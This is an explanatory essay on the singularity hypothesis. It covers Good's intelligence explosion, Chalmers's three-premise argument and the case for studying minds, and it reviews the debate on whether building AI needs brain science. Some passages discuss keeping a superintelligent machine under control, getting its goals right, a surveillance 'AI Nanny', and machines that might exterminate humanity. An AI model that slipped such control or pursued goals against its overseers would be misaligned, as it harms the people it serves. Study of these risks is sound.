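# The singularity as a reason to study how minds work, and the assumption that AI will approach human-level minds

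## What the singularity hypothesis claims

The singularity hypothesis is that machines able to design better machines would start a chain of successors, each more capable than the last, and that machine intelligence would quickly rise far above the human level. Writers on the subject call this rise an intelligence explosion. The idea goes back to the statistician Irving John Good, who published the best-known statement of it in 1965. For decades people discussed it mostly outside universities, in popular books and on internet forums. The philosopher David Chalmers thought this was a pity, and in 2010 he set out the hypothesis as an argument with premises and a conclusion.

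### Good's inference

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A program that proves theorems better than any mathematician but cannot plan an experiment does not qualify. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would by definition do it better than people. Good inferred that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, that human intelligence would fall far behind, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

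In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) fills in a step that Good left implicit. Suppose that people design the first ultraintelligent machine. Since it is a better designer than they are, it can design something more intelligent than the best machine people can design. But it is itself a machine that people can design, so it can design something more intelligent than itself. The argument so far follows almost entirely from Good's definition. Extending it to later generations requires further assumptions, because the definition compares the machine with people, not with its successor. It doesn't guarantee that the successor, though more intelligent, is also a better designer, or that the gains stay large from one generation to the next.

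Good added that the machine would be the last necessary invention only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers's quotation of the passage omits this condition, but Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, keeps it. Good (1959) had already raised the worry six years before that passage, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, where he wrote of an "explosion" that would begin once a good enough machine started designing a better one. He thought that whether utopia or extermination followed would depend on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

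### Three meanings of "singularity"

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function stops being well behaved, for instance by going to infinity. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of accelerating technology as approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the term its present use in articles of 1983 and 1993. He thought von Neumann had meant ordinary progress, not superhuman intellect. People have since applied the word to at least three different claims. Chalmers takes this division from an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) published on its blog.

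Yudkowsky associates one sense of the singularity, accelerating change, with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. On this view, technological change speeds up because each advance helps produce the next, yet people expect the future to bring only about as much change as the past did. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2004) estimated that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the pace when he wrote. The strong form of the claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so one can predict fairly precisely when a given technology, including AI, will arrive.

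Vinge saw the singularity as a limit on prediction. Once something more intelligent than a human exists, he wrote, "our old models must be discarded". Yudkowsky explains the strong form of this claim with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Anyone who could predict its moves would have to play at its level, and by the same reasoning nobody can predict what a superhuman intelligence would do. Vinge thought that computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human intellect might produce the superhuman mind, as well as AI, and he suspected that building up from existing humans was the easier way.

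The remaining sense is Good's intelligence explosion. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence can lead to further improvements in intelligence. Yudkowsky compares the strong version to nuclear fission: if each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, the process accelerates until it meets physical limits, and if the average stays below one, it dies out.

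These claims support one another in their modest forms but, as Yudkowsky points out, conflict in their strong forms. Someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines to predict what 2099 will be like is denying both that such machines make prediction impossible and that they speed up progress. The labels classify claims better than people, though, because one person can make all three kinds of claim. Within a few paragraphs of the same article, Vinge based his expectation of superhuman intelligence on the steady trend in computer hardware, described a runaway in which machines create more intelligent machines, and concluded that what lay beyond was unknowable.

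The idea of a speed explosion, as Chalmers calls it, explains why the hypothesis has a mathematical name. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described one in 1985. If processors double in speed for every two years of work by their designers, and the designers are themselves programs running on those processors, then the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is four years, and speed would double infinitely many times in that period. Physics rules out the infinite limit, and a faster machine is not necessarily a more intelligent one. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, and he keeps the word "singularity" for the intelligence explosion that Good described, whether or not speed also explodes or anything becomes infinite. This sense is the useful one for deciding whether to study minds, because the explosion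 depends on the machines' own abilities, so facts about intelligence could bear on whether it happens.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers uses "AI" more narrowly than most people do. It means artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

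1. Equivalence: there will be AI, before long, absent defeaters.
2. Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.

It follows that, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must reject a premise, and their position depends on which one they reject. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Singularity* (2012), a post on a philosophy blog, arranges the positions on a scale: no human-level AI, human-level AI but nothing beyond it, AI above the human level without a runaway, and a full intelligence explosion. The post adds that many of the practical consequences, good and bad, would follow from AI+ alone, though perhaps in milder form.

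Chalmers deliberately sets loose time limits. By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" he means within decades, although he considers "within years" not unreasonable. "Before too long" is the sum of the three intervals, which he rounds to "within centuries," allowing an extra century or so. Most advocates had spoken of decades for the whole process. The loose limits make the argument hard to refute by waiting, since the premises could still be true if a forecast for a particular decade failed. They also mean that the argument doesn't support any near date. A rise from human level to superintelligence that took several decades would still satisfy the premises, which stretches the meaning of "explosion."

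Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising a capacity they have to create intelligent systems. His examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A nuclear war might destroy the means, or people might decide that a singularity would be bad and stop the research. He did not define a defeater as anything that would prevent a singularity, which would have made the conclusion nearly trivial. Chalmers concedes that a shortage of resources could be classed either as a defeater or as a sign that the capacity was never there. For example, an AI system might be able to design its successor only if it had ten times the computing hardware. The argument survives if this shortage counts as a defeater, but the amplification premise is false if it means the system lacks the capacity.

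Chalmers defends the equivalence premise mainly on the grounds that the brain is a machine which people will eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight. For the extension premise, he argues that whatever method first yields AI will probably be extendible, meaning that people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not extendible in this sense, since it produces human-level intelligence but offers no obvious way to go beyond it. Computer programs and learning algorithms nearly always leave room for improvement.

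Chalmers supports amplification by putting Good's reasoning in the form of a mathematical induction. Call the first system above the human level AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. If every system AIₙ creates a successor AIₙ₊₁ that exceeds it by at least δ, then enough steps lead to AI++. To answer the objection that many equal steps might still fall short, Chalmers allows δ to be a ratio, so that the gains compound. To show that each system can create the next, he needs what he calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards it as the most crucial assumption in the argument and gives an example of how it might fail. If a 10% gain leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on by halves, intelligence keeps increasing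 but never gets more than about 21% above its starting point. The thesis only has to hold for enough steps to reach superintelligence, which might be a hundred.

The argument assumes that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems, even ones as different as a person and a computer. Otherwise, "more intelligent than the most intelligent human" has no definite meaning. Many psychologists accept a general factor of intelligence, called g, because people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others. Critics reply that g is a statistical artefact, or that a correlation found among humans need not hold among machines. The argument also depends on the choice of scale. Chalmers admits that if it succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled version of that measure, perhaps a logarithmic one.

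Chalmers avoids relying on the notion of general intelligence. He considers a capacity G that amplifies itself, so that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with still more, and a capacity H that people care about and that rises with G. If people can build a system that exceeds them in G, then absent defeaters both capacities will explode. G might be the ability to program and H some kind of reasoning. Philosophical Disquisitions therefore treats the dispute over general intelligence as a red herring. That goes a little too far, because the reformulation replaces one general assumption with a separate factual question about whether each capacity rises with G. Chalmers finds the link more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

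Chalmers also stipulates that, for the purposes of the argument, only behaviour counts as evidence of intelligence. A system that produces superintelligent outputs is AI++ whether or not it is conscious and whatever goes on inside it, because its effects on the world would be the same. The equivalence premise therefore concerns how well a machine performs, and leaves open whether it works anything like a human mind. In principle, a system well below the human level overall could still start the recursion if it were good at improving itself, though he saw no clear example of one.

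### How developers make current AI

Chalmers named four possible routes to AI: emulating a brain, evolving programs by variation and selection, writing the program directly, and machine learning. Today's leading systems come from machine learning. They are built around a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers start with random parameters and train the network on enormous quantities of data, mostly text, to predict each next word or word fragment. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm calculates which small change to each parameter would have reduced the error, and makes those changes. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, its attempts are scored, and further adjustments make highly rated behaviour more likely. The scores may come from people, another model, or an automatic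 check such as whether code passes its tests. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an article on an international scientific assessment, reports that improvements now come increasingly from refinement after the initial training. Developers choose the network's structure, the data and the scoring, but they do not write the resulting mechanism. Trying to find out what that mechanism is has become a research field called interpretability.

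Developers now use "recursive self-improvement" for a different version of Good's loop, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. These systems write training code, run experiments and build tests for a successor. The successor is a separate network that someone still has to train on a great deal of hardware. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) therefore asks what the "self" refers to.

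As of late 2026, there is some evidence of the loop in practice. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by an employee of OpenAI, the non-profit evaluator METR judged that by October OpenAI's rival Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Salvaggio reports that METR attributed some 80% of the acceleration to AI help with code, though with "substantial uncertainty". Sceptics object that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence and that its spending on computing hardware has grown even faster. But *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reported that some of the field's pioneers had warned in September that the world is not ready for a rapid intelligence explosion.

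Two claims about minds have accompanied this prospect since the beginning. The first is that people have reason to find out how minds work because a singularity may be coming. Good held a version of it, writing that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require more understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. The second is an assumption that advanced AI will approach a human-level mind. Good leaned that way too when he guessed that man would build the machine "in his own image". The first claim could hold without the second. Even if AI turned out to be nothing like a human mind, people might, for instance, need a general account of minds to keep the machine under control.

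## The argument from a coming singularity to the study of minds

Good opened his 1965 paper by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He then claimed that its designers must understand more about the brain or human thought. In his 1959 lecture, he had quoted the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, who said that the brain may be an imperfect thinking machine but is the only one available. A few paragraphs of the 1965 paper cover the intelligence explosion, and much of the rest is a theory of how the brain stores memories and meanings.

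### Good's subassembly theory

Good started from the work of the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that the brain thinks using "cell assemblies". An assembly is a very large group of neurons that all fire at least once within about a quarter to half a second. While active, it suppresses much of the rest of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, so no other assembly can be very active at the same time. Each assembly corresponds roughly to one conscious thought, such as a word or a familiar phrase, and a ten-second sentence would take about twenty of them.

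Good added the subassembly to explain how one thought leads to the next. A subassembly is a smaller group of neurons with denser connections among themselves. When an assembly tires and breaks up, some of its subassemblies stay active, typically for about ten seconds, without dominating the cortex. These subassemblies, the assembly that has just fired, and current sensory input all help determine which assembly fires next. The more subassemblies two assemblies share, the more readily one activates the other.

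Good's example was people who can recite hundreds of digits of π. Suppose each digit has one assembly. The digit 6 alone can't call up the right successor, because different digits follow 6 in different places. But if no run of six digits occurs twice in the first 500, then any six consecutive digits fix the next one, and 415926 always leads to 5. Each assembly leaves behind subassemblies that die out after different intervals, so those still active show which digits have passed and how long ago. He pointed out that measuring how slowly a person can recite and still be correct could show something about the number of subassemblies and how long they last.

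On this theory, long-term memory lies in the strengths of the connections between neurons. A connection has a small chance of growing stronger when it helps make a neuron fire, and a small chance of growing weaker when it is idle. Good also needed something to stop an assembly from spreading across the whole cortex, a difficulty that Hebb's critic Peter Milner had raised. Good supposed that a region deeper in the brain damps the cortex's activity as it rises.

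Good then used the theory to say what meaning is, physically. The meaning of a statement to a particular hearer is the difference it makes to what the hearer will think next. Let H be the sequence of assemblies so far, G the hearer's frame of mind and A a possible next assembly. As a first approximation, the meaning of a statement S consists of the values, for every A, H and G, of

log [ P(A | H, G, S) / P(A | H, G, not-S) ]

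The top line is the probability that the thought A comes next if the hearer learns that S is true, and the bottom line is the probability if the hearer learns that S is false. The value is positive when the first probability is higher. Good considered comparing S with hearing nothing, but that figure depends on how firmly the hearer already believed S, which should have little to do with what S means.

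Good cared about meaning because it saves storage. If people can express each proposition in a hundred different ways, a brain that stored every wording separately would need a hundred times the space for the propositions and ten thousand times the space for the links between pairs of them. Good said the hundred was a guess, but the saving would matter in a machine that was bound to be very expensive. He estimated that simulating all of a man's neurons might cost a hundred billion dollars, and he doubted that anyone would provide more than about a hundred million pounds. A designer who couldn't afford to copy everything would have to guess which features of the brain are needed for thinking and which exist only for biochemical reasons. Good thought that without better theory, this might take a prohibitive number of experiments.

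Good weakened his own case in two ways. He expected the artificial network to learn most of what it needed about meaning through reward and punishment, as a child does, so its designers would not have to solve every problem of semantics. He also thought that money and complexity could substitute for clever design. A well-designed machine with a billion components might do no better than a carelessly designed one with ten trillion. If so, understanding the brain would reduce the hardware needed by a factor of ten thousand, but people could do without that understanding if hardware became cheap enough.

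### Three arguments that writers run together

Good's opening lines contain only one of three arguments that lead from a possible singularity to the study of minds. The building argument, as one might call it, goes like this:

1. People have strong reason to build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. They cannot build one without understanding more about the brain or human thought.
3. So they have strong reason to study the brain and human thought.

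Good supported the first premise by estimating that the machine would be worth a million times as much to the world as the economist John Maynard Keynes, though he admitted that "the sign is uncertain". Kurzweil expected engineers to reach human-level AI by reverse-engineering the brain. Chalmers notes that Kurzweil's date of 2030 relies on an estimate of when people will be able to emulate an entire brain. But a team could copy a brain neuron by neuron and still not know why it works, so this route supports the second premise only if reverse-engineering means finding the brain's principles.

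The AI researcher Igor Aleksander used much the same premise to argue that the singularity is far off. He held that designing something more intelligent than a human requires complete self-knowledge and a complete cognitive psychology. In a 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers answered that brute-force emulation would need little theory, and that artificial evolution and machine learning might take a route quite unlike that of human intelligence. His answer counts equally against Good's argument, and today's leading AI systems did come from machine learning.

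The forecasting argument doesn't depend on how anyone builds the machines:

1. If an intelligence explosion is possible, people need to know whether to expect one and how fast it would be, because the right policies differ.
2. The answer depends on facts about intelligence, especially on how far a gain in intelligence helps to produce further gains.
3. So people have reason to study intelligence.

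Chalmers argues that nobody can settle whether an intelligence explosion might happen without better understanding what intelligence is. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrates this by returning to his comparison with nuclear fission. Enrico Fermi's team started the first man-made chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction's growth depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. Fermi ran his pile of uranium and graphite at k = 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It rose this slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had given k = 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi could keep the pile below the point where immediate neutrons alone would sustain its growth because he understood uranium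 atoms, whereas someone who had only watched the meter and expected the trend to continue might have blown up part of the university.

Yudkowsky wants to know the equivalent of k for thinking, though he does not claim that AI will behave like uranium. People know much less about thinking than Fermi knew about neutrons, so he hopes only for rough answers. He says that probably nobody can work out when an explosion would occur.

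The second premise is disputable because it may be possible to forecast without a theory of minds. *Introduction* (Awret, 2012), which opens a symposium on Chalmers's paper, reports that the economist Robin Hanson bases his expectations mainly on exponential long-run economic trends and less on Good's recursion. Yudkowsky answers that all past growth came from people who could not enlarge or speed up their own brains, so the trend may not continue once there are machines that can. Even so, he thinks the problem looks more like economics than computer science. Someone persuaded by the forecasting argument might learn more from studying returns on research than neurons.

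Then there is the steering argument:

1. An intelligence explosion could go very well or very badly, and people may be able to influence which.
2. To influence it for the better, they need to understand what gives a machine its goals, how intelligence relates to values, and which beings are conscious.
3. So people have reason to study minds.

Chalmers has the most to say about this argument. If values are independent of intelligence, as he and most AI researchers tend to think, a superintelligent machine could pursue any goal, and its designers must get the goal right. If reasoning well tends to improve a being's values, there is less to fear. Yudkowsky agrees with Chalmers, writing that whether a powerful AI is good or bad would depend strictly on its goals, and much of the later safety research starts from this view. Consciousness and personal identity matter because people might join the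 machines by uploading, which means transferring their minds to computers. If an upload is not conscious, or is a different person, then someone who uploads has died. People could not find out whether an upload is conscious or the same person just by learning to control machines.

The building argument can fail even if the others hold. If developers produced superhuman systems by training ever larger networks, without ever learning how people think, they would still need to know whether such systems can go on improving themselves and what goals they have. Both questions would be harder to answer because the developers could not infer the answers from the design. The steering argument could also hold if the forecasting argument fails, because people take precautions against events they cannot predict. If Prinz, discussed below, is right that humanity is doomed whatever it does, the steering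 argument fails, though people might still be curious about the forecast.

The building argument supports studying the human brain, while the others support studying either minds in general or particular machines. In *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, a public conversation with Dennett, Chalmers said that all the human minds that have ever existed are "just the tiniest corner of this space of possible minds". Someone who studied only human minds might learn little about a machine whose mind was very different.

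### Whether to study minds now

None of this yet shows that anyone should start studying minds now, because the knowledge might hasten the danger it was meant to address. If people must understand thought before they can build an ultraintelligent machine, each discovery about thought brings the machine closer, and someone who fears it has reason not to study minds.

Good wanted the machine early, so he would have welcomed research into minds speeding up its development. For everyone else, the objection is strongest where the building argument is strongest, which is when developers need knowledge of minds. If they don't need it, the research speeds them up less, though it may still save them a good deal of hardware. The objection also applies to some topics far more than others. A better learning rule copied from the cortex would help anyone build the machine, but a proof that uploads are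 conscious would help hardly anyone do so. Knowledge of how a system's goals arise is harder to place, because people could use it both to control the system and to make it more capable. Nuclear physics had a similar dual use, since the physics that let Fermi shut the pile down after twenty-eight minutes also let engineers make bombs.

Awret describes a proposal by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel to build an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system with powers of surveillance. It would delay the singularity until people understood how to bring it about in a good way, or prevent it forever. But people would have to make this superhuman system safe before they had the understanding they were waiting for.

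The opposite worry is that the knowledge will come too late. Chalmers says that the singularity raises some of the hardest traditional questions in philosophy, which philosophers have been slow to settle. In 2010 there seemed to be time, because he thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100 but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. The worry looks more serious in late 2026, after the pioneers' warning that Olson reported.

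Chalmers answers that nobody can judge whether thinking about a singularity is useless until people have done a good deal of it. He argues that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it. This is persuasive, but it justifies only a small research field, not turning psychology and neuroscience as a whole towards the singularity. Yudkowsky's approach helps with choosing topics, since he looks for questions that are both valuable and possibly answerable, and gives up on the rest.

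Some understanding can only come after a system exists, because people need to study the system itself. Chalmers allows for this with brain emulation, where the theory could come once researchers can experiment on the emulation. Interpretability has also developed this way, with researchers trying to explain networks that had already been trained. If the machine itself told people how to control it, as Good hoped, they would have to trust its advice before they could check it.

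### The dispute over academic neglect

Chalmers complained that academics had neglected the singularity, with exceptions such as Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had organised symposia on superintelligent machines in 1999 and 2000. He suspected that the idea's speculative flavour had put others off. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* then collected 26 commentaries on his paper. By his count, four endorsed the singularity wholeheartedly, about eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and about seven rejected it outright. Only three of the 26 dealt mainly with how to make the singularity go well, the question that gives the subject most of its urgency.

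Some critics thought the case too weak to deserve much attention. After a talk by Chalmers, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci accused him on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) of shifting the burden of proof. He also said that the exception for "defeaters" reduced the argument to the claim that something is true unless something proves it false. Chalmers's 2010 paper partly answers this objection by defining defeaters more narrowly. Pigliucci also complained that intelligence is a notoriously difficult concept to unpack. This weakens any confident prediction of an explosion but not the forecasting argument, which requires only that people understand intelligence too poorly to make predictions.

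The philosopher Jesse Prinz objected to Chalmers's reasoning, but not to the decision to study the subject. In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, Prinz (2013) wrote that the reasoning "proves both too much and too little". He argued that if a singularity is likely, it has probably happened already, because superintelligent beings would run so many simulations that most minds like ours would be inside one. He added that our creators would probably destroy us before we became a threat to them. Chalmers replied that such beings would run most of their simulations in bulk to gather statistics, without observing them, and would have little to fear from the inhabitants. Prinz also suggested that humanity might end first in more ordinary ways, through disease, environmental destruction or weapons. Chalmers accepted these as possible defeaters.

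Others said that people should spend their time on something else. The AI researcher Drew McDermott named environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett named our dependence on the Internet. Dennett began his commentary by praising Chalmers's clarity and fairness, in a passage that Man Without Qualities' *Chalmers’ Singularity* (2012) reprinted. He then put the singularity aside to argue about consciousness. Chalmers thought the mistake in these objections was obvious, since one topic can be more important than another without making the other unimportant, and there are enough people to work on both.

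This reply doesn't fully answer Dennett's later argument. *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (Dennett, 2015) argues that alarm about the singularity distracts people from a nearer danger, handing authority to machines that don't understand what they are doing. If attention is scarce, one subject can crowd out another even when both deserve study. But Dennett's own worry is also a reason to study minds. He thought that people always credit machines with more understanding than they have, and so trust them where they shouldn't. Correcting that error requires finding out what the machines understand. Dennett also observed that AI had recently advanced by turning away from human thought processes, and that its success was leading cognitive scientists to borrow its methods to study the brain. Good had expected the study of the brain to help AI more than the reverse.

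The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber thought it was philosophers who had neglected work on self-improving AI. In *Philosophers & futurists, catch up*, Schmidhuber (2012) claimed that this work was already well ahead of what they knew, and told them to stop rehashing the topics of the previous millennium. His advice is useful for the forecasting argument, which depends on how well machines can improve themselves, but less useful for working out whether a person would survive being uploaded.

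## Whether building advanced AI requires understanding the mind

Good's case for studying the brain rests on the premise that nobody can build an ultraintelligent machine without understanding more about the brain or human thought. When Chalmers questioned this premise in 2012, he could point only to methods that might one day work. Developers have since trained systems that hold conversations, write programs and prove theorems, although nobody has a settled theory of how people do these things. So the premise is already false for much of what people once thought required such a theory, though it could still be true of the abilities that current systems lack.

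### The complexity brake

*The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 MIT Technology Review article by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves, disputes Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity around 2045. Allen and Greaves argued that running existing software on faster machines would not bring about a singularity, because someone also has to create smarter software, and that requires a scientific understanding of human cognition. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, which sets out the argument as premises, lists three possible sources of the software: a detailed understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent to a brain built from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected none of these by 2045.

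Allen and Greaves expected brain science to be slow because of the "complexity brake". As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they usually need more specialised knowledge to describe it, and their theories grow more complicated. Kurzweil's date would therefore require "a massive acceleration of our scientific progress" in understanding the brain, according to a passage reprinted in *Existential risk from AI*. Allen and Greaves also thought that a map of the brain would not be enough. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats their comparison with a bird, whose complete anatomy would not explain how it flies.

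In a reply reprinted in the blog post *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), Kurzweil first complained that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book and had cited only an essay from 2001. His main answer was that the brain's design cannot contain more information than the genome. He estimated that the genome holds about 50 million bytes without its repetition, and that roughly half of that is for the brain, which is less than many commercial programs contain. He argued that the cortex looks more complicated than it is because it repeats similar circuits an enormous number of times.

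The size of the genome limits the length of the instructions for growing a brain, but not the effort needed to understand the result. A short program can behave in ways that nobody can work out by reading it, and the genome acts inside a living body that then learns for years. Kurzweil and Allen both expected knowledge of the brain to supply the software, and disagreed mainly about when. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, rejected this shared assumption, arguing that people can scan and simulate a system they don't understand.

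Developers ended up writing the software from scratch. Allen and Greaves noted that children first learn about the world in general and then specialise, whereas AI researchers built systems with deep knowledge of one narrow area and hoped to combine them. Today's developers train a network on all kinds of text and then refine it for particular work. They fixed the weakness Allen and Greaves had identified, but did so without the brain science that was supposed to come first. The forecast could still be correct, as it runs to 2045.

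### What learning systems lacked in 2016

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) looked to cognitive science instead of brain anatomy to identify the abilities AI lacked. They distinguished recognising patterns from building models of the world. A pattern recogniser learns which features go with which answer. Someone with such a model can also explain what happened, imagine what might have happened, and plan. Lake and colleagues thought that the neural networks of the day mostly recognised patterns, while human thought is fundamentally model building.

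"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" proposes several ingredients that a human-like learner would need. Infants already have some intuitive physics, such as expecting solid objects to persist and to move in plausible ways. They also have some intuitive psychology, which includes understanding that other people have goals and beliefs. Later learning builds on both to form models of what causes what. People learn these models quickly because they can build new ideas out of old parts (compositionality) and because earlier learning makes later learning easier (learning-to-learn). After seeing an unfamiliar handwritten character once, a person can recognise new examples of it, draw new ones and identify its strokes. By contrast, the standard set of images for training a machine to read handwritten digits has about 6,000 examples of each digit.

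The best-known illustration in the paper is Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes and must get inside before time runs out. Lake and colleagues compared human players with the Deep Q-Network (DQN), which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind had published in 2015. The DQN received the screen's pixels and learned by trial and error which moves raised the score. It reached human level or better on 29 of 49 Atari games but did badly at Frostbite, where players must plan several steps ahead. The DQN had about 924 hours of practice at each game and went over each frame about eight more times, while a professional gamer had about two hours. At Frostbite, the DQN still scored less than 10% of what the professional did.

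Improved versions soon reached 83% and 96% of the professional's score. But the 83% version also needed long practice. It scored below 3.5% after two hours, about 19% after 116 and 46% after 231. Random play gets about 1.5%. In an informal test, two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and then matched or beat the professional within 15 to 20 minutes of practice. People could also take up a new goal at once, such as getting the lowest possible score or beating a friend by only a little, while the DQN would have needed retraining.

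A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair, because a human player brings years of experience to the game and the DQN starts with none. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point. People never start from scratch, so a machine meant to learn the way they do must be able to use earlier knowledge.

Those scores are now out of date. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a larger Atari set, though with far more practice than any person could have. A year later EfficientZero beat the human score on the median game of a 26-game set after about two hours of play at each. It did this by learning a model of how each game would respond and using that model to plan, much as Lake and colleagues had recommended.

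Language models made a bigger difference. A person can give one a new goal in a sentence, and it can often pick up a new task from a few examples without any change to its parameters. But it has trained on more text than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes, so the reviewer's complaint would now apply the other way round. Lake and colleagues had accepted that networks might acquire the missing structure from earlier tasks instead of having it built in, so this outcome is compatible with their diagnosis. However, the improvement came mostly from more data and computation, and little of it came from studies of infants. Much of the gap in efficiency also remains, because a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction as much language.

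"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" claimed only that reverse-engineering human solutions would help with things people still did better, which in 2016 included speech recognition and understanding language. It did not claim that all advanced AI must wait for cognitive science. It concerned machines meant to learn and think like people, and it called the alternative of ignoring human cognition "perfectly reasonable and useful".

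### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Reverse-engineering the brain would help only if it can succeed. Slow progress in neuroscience is usually explained by a shortage of data. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested this explanation on the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced the connections of its 3,510 transistors and written a simulation accurate enough to run games. Jonas and Kording could therefore record every transistor without error while the simulated chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which they treated as three behaviours of an animal.

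They also knew what a good answer would look like. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and either changes the numbers in its registers or exchanges data with the outside. An arithmetic unit made of simple adding circuits does the sums. Electrical engineering students routinely learn this.

Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording applied the same method to the chip by removing its transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 prevented all the games from starting. Removing any of the others stopped only one or two games. These transistors do elementary jobs, such as helping to add two digits, that one game happened to need during start-up and another did not, so it would be wrong to conclude that any of them is specifically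 for Donkey Kong.

Other methods found equally misleading patterns. Some transistors switched on more often when the last pixel displayed had a particular brightness, much as some neurons respond to particular sights, but the examples shown had no direct role in setting brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms like brain waves, but these were by-products of the computation. An algorithm for identifying cell types from wiring found several, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor.

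Granger causality is a test of whether one signal's past helps to predict another. It correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, where the chip keeps results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Jonas and Kording also compressed the activity of all the transistors into six underlying signals, some of which matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. These are real features of the chip, but someone who knew only these would be far from understanding how it carries out a program.

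The experiment supports Allen and Greaves against Kurzweil on one point. Complete and noiseless recordings, which neuroscientists do not have for the brain, did not produce an understanding of even a simple device, so better scanners may not be enough to understand the brain. However, the experiment used standard textbook methods, and Jonas and Kording thought they might have learned more by making the chip repeat a single operation. A brain also differs from a processor in that it evolved and its cells are noisy and far more varied than transistors. Jonas and Kording suggested using chips to develop better methods, because researchers can check the results against how the chip actually works.

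The failure matters to AI developers only if they need to understand the brain's principles. The simulation ran the games using an accurate wiring diagram and the behaviour of a single kind of transistor, without drawing on any of the analyses. A developer who trains a network from scratch doesn't even need the wiring diagram.

### The comparison with flight and the bitter lesson

The standard argument against waiting for brain science is a comparison with flight. Lake and colleagues quote it from the AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote that people succeeded when they "stopped imitating birds and started using wind tunnels and learning about aerodynamics". This is a good argument against copying the brain but a weaker one against theory, since aerodynamics is itself a theory and applies to birds as well as aeroplanes. By the same reasoning, AI developers could ignore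 neurons but might still need a general theory of intelligence. Allen and Greaves used birds to argue the opposite, but they were considering how to simulate an actual bird, which does require knowing how that bird works.

Modern AI developers have had many ways to test their systems but little theory to explain the results. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a network's errors in predicting text fell smoothly as they increased its parameters, its data and the computation spent on training. The relation was a power law, so each tenfold increase reduced the error by about the same proportion. Developers could measure this relation on small networks and use it to plan larger ones without knowing why it held, but they could not use it to predict which new abilities would appear.

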